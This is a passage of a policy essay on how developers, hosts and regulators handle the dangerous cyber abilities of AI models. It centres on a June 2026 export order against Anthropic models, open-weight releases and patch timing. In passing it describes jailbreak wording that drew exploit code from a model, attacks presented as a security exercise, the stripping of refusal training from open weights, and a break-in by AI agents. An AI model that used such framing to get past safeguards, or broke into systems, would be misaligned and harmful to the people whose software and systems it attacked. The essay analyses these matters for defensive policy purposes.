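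Developers can also vet users in advance. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that in September Anthropic still limited the upgraded Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios. Both companies designed these tiers for new models, but a developer could move an old model into one if a retest found a dangerous ability. That would take the model away from customers who had built products on it, so the developer would want solid evidence first.

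### The order of June 2026

A developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, even from other companies' servers. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

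In a letter, Rep. Liccardo described the order as a licence requirement under a 2018 export-control law and a "significant new application" of that law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not disclose the order, so most of what the public knows about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order.

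By Anthropic's account, the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same work. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic names in its test of the demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

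On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after reviewing "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless programming work more often. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the company agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

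The withdrawal was very disruptive, since by Anthropic's count it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little, because they could have done the same things with models already on the market. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but Commerce has not published evidence against it. An up-to-date public record of what older models can do would have let officials check the claim before they sent the order.

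This is an unusual argument for retesting old models, because the benefit lies in better decisions about new ones. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their first criterion is capability gain, meaning how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, weaker AI models among them. If S(new) is what the jailbroken model can do on some set of tasks and S(old) is what the best widely available tool can do, the gain is roughly

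S(new) − S(old)

A regulator who takes S(old) from tests at launch, with an old scaffold and a small token budget, will set it too low and overestimate how serious the jailbreak is. The other three criteria don't require retesting older models. They are how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

Z.ai gave its subscribers GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, and published the weights on June 16, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The timing suited critics of the order, but the release doesn't show that withdrawing Mythos 5 was pointless, because Mythos 5 was far better at building exploits. A more lasting problem for regulators is that no similar order could have removed GLM-5.2 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

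### What a developer gives up with the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up monitoring, classifiers and bans, as AISI notes, and users can often reverse the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Copies also spread fast. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 25. noze found that by September 2, users had downloaded it 94,403 times from Z.ai's Hugging Face page and had downloaded one set of compressed versions, made by another group, 74,544 times. The number of people with a copy is lower, because the same user may download a model repeatedly. But if Z.ai had found a serious problem that day and deleted its page, the existing copies would have kept working.

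Developers can therefore act reliably only before they publish a model's weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, during which only selected security partners could use the model's most sensitive abilities. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

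Z.ai released the weights eleven days after the announcement, three days earlier than planned. The delay was a small burden for Z.ai, but there is little evidence that it made anyone safer. The model card, which accompanies the weights, gives benchmark scores but no results from the safety tests. Z.ai had also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and maintainers can't repair thousands of flaws in eleven days. A short delay could still expose a problem bad enough to stop a release. Such a delay would be more convincing if the developer said in advance what result would lead it to keep the weights private, and released them when the tests were finished instead of on a fixed date.

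*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep requiring organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. A developer can't do the same for a model whose weights it has published, but it could publish a less capable version and offer the stronger one only through its own service.

A developer also chooses what to train the model to do. Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and the model's skill at exploiting them then grew faster than the company had expected. Z.ai could have left that training out of the version it published. That version would have been less useful to defenders, and general programming training might have taught it some of the skill anyway. Someone with the weights could also try to add the missing skill, but would need practice environments, expertise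 and computing power. Leaving the skill out therefore still helps by making an attack harder, even if not impossible.

### Controls by companies that host open models

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so customers often pay a hosting company to run it. That company sees their requests and can filter them, keep logs and close accounts, much as Anthropic can. It can buy filtering tools or use ones that others have released, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

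So far, hosts have used this power sparingly. Ament and colleagues note that Z.ai's own service was among those that let Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox go ahead. They had presented the work as a security exercise, as an attacker might also do. A host with strict filters would lose some defenders as customers and might lose others to a less careful rival.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 contains one control on hosts. A company whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion a year must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Hosts below that threshold are exempt even if they do no monitoring, and the requirement doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version under a standard licence. Z.ai may also have commercial motives for the clause, since it gives the company a say over whether its largest potential rivals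 can host the model.

Host controls would be more useful if they depended on a model's abilities instead of the host's revenue. For instance, a regulator could require every host above a modest size to monitor any open-weight model that scored above a set level on a hacking test. An attacker could still run the model privately, but would need the hardware and the skill to use it. The rule would most affect attackers who rent access because it is cheap and easy.

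### Getting ahead of the attackers

The other way to address a dangerous ability is to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give defenders early access to the strongest closed models, so they can do this before open models have the same abilities. OpenAI has also started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits to improve open-source software. Developers of open models can help too. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects with a GLM model if their maintainers ask.

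Early access produces findings, but users are safer only when they install the fixes. Ament and colleagues argue that even the weekly updates of Firefox and Chrome may be too slow. Suppose a fix is visible in public code for G hours before users receive it, and an attacker needs E hours to turn it into a working exploit. Users are then exposed for up to

G − E hours

If Mozilla delivers a fix a week after publishing it, G is 168 hours. GLM-5.3's fastest success took 12 hours, which would leave users exposed for 156 hours. An attacker who needed the full 48 hours that Epoch AI allowed would still have 120. To prevent any exposure to an attack as fast as GLM-5.3's, Mozilla would have to deliver each fix within 12 hours of publishing it.

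That would be hard to do safely, because a rushed update can break the browser for millions of people. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fix out of public code until the update is ready, which reduces G to almost nothing without rushing the tests. They also suggest moving security fixes from test versions to the main release sooner. Secrecy won't help forever, though. Anthropic has shown that Mythos could work out flaws from Windows updates without seeing the source code, and open-weight models may learn to do the same.

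Repeated tests of released models would show defenders how quickly E is falling. Running Epoch AI's Firefox test every few months, with newer scaffolds and any new open-weight models, would be fairly cheap if the environment could be reused, since most of the original cost was preparation. If the time fell from 12 hours to two, browser makers would know that even delivering fixes within 12 hours was no longer enough.

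### Whether restrictions disarm defenders

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter from security experts in response to the June order. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter called for the government to rescind the controls. Its signatories argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the order did nothing but take the best tools from defenders. They called the order unilateral disarmament, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

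Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then help stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit to defenders, because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His reply is persuasive for organisations that are slow to install fixes, since a better model does little for a hospital that takes a year to replace a vulnerable system. It is less persuasive for Hugging Face, which had the staff to use a capable model immediately and needed one during an emergency.

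Developers could meet part of the objection by vetting incident-response teams before an emergency and giving them a way to lift the filters within minutes. That would still leave out independent researchers and small companies that nobody has thought to approve. A good open-weight model may be the best tool available to them, so any rule that delays its release has a real drawback for them.

The order is a poor test of restrictions in general because in practice it covered American defenders as well as foreign ones, and it began with no public explanation. The signatories disagreed about regulating AI, but all wanted any controls to follow a transparent process based on scientific evaluation. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open legal process. A restriction would be much easier to defend if the model could do something no freely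 available model can, and showing that it could requires current tests of the freely available models.

### When a duty to retest would pay off

A duty to retest older models makes most sense for closed models still on sale. Their developers can add a classifier, restrict access to a model or withdraw it, and often only they can run the tests without interference from safeguards. They also have little commercial reason to look for problems in a product that customers like. Rerunning AISI's narrow cyber tasks would cost a few thousand dollars per model, a trivial amount for companies of their size. The duty should cover any older model that receives requests a newer one has blocked.

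For open-weight models, a legal duty to test is worthwhile if it falls on a public body and the results lead to further action. For example, hosts could be required to monitor a model depending on its score, or the results could be published as a baseline for judging jailbreaks in newer models. Without such follow-up, a regular testing programme at AISI or CAISI would do just as well. Both can test downloaded weights without anyone's permission, and defenders can use the results whether or not the law required the tests.

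Several other actions don't depend on retesting old models. Account bans are based on what users do, and a delay before publishing weights is based on tests of the new model. Early access, faster updates and well-maintained networks are worth paying for regardless of how an old model scores on its next test. Requiring Z.ai to retest GLM-5.2 would add little, because Z.ai cannot change the copies that other people hold.
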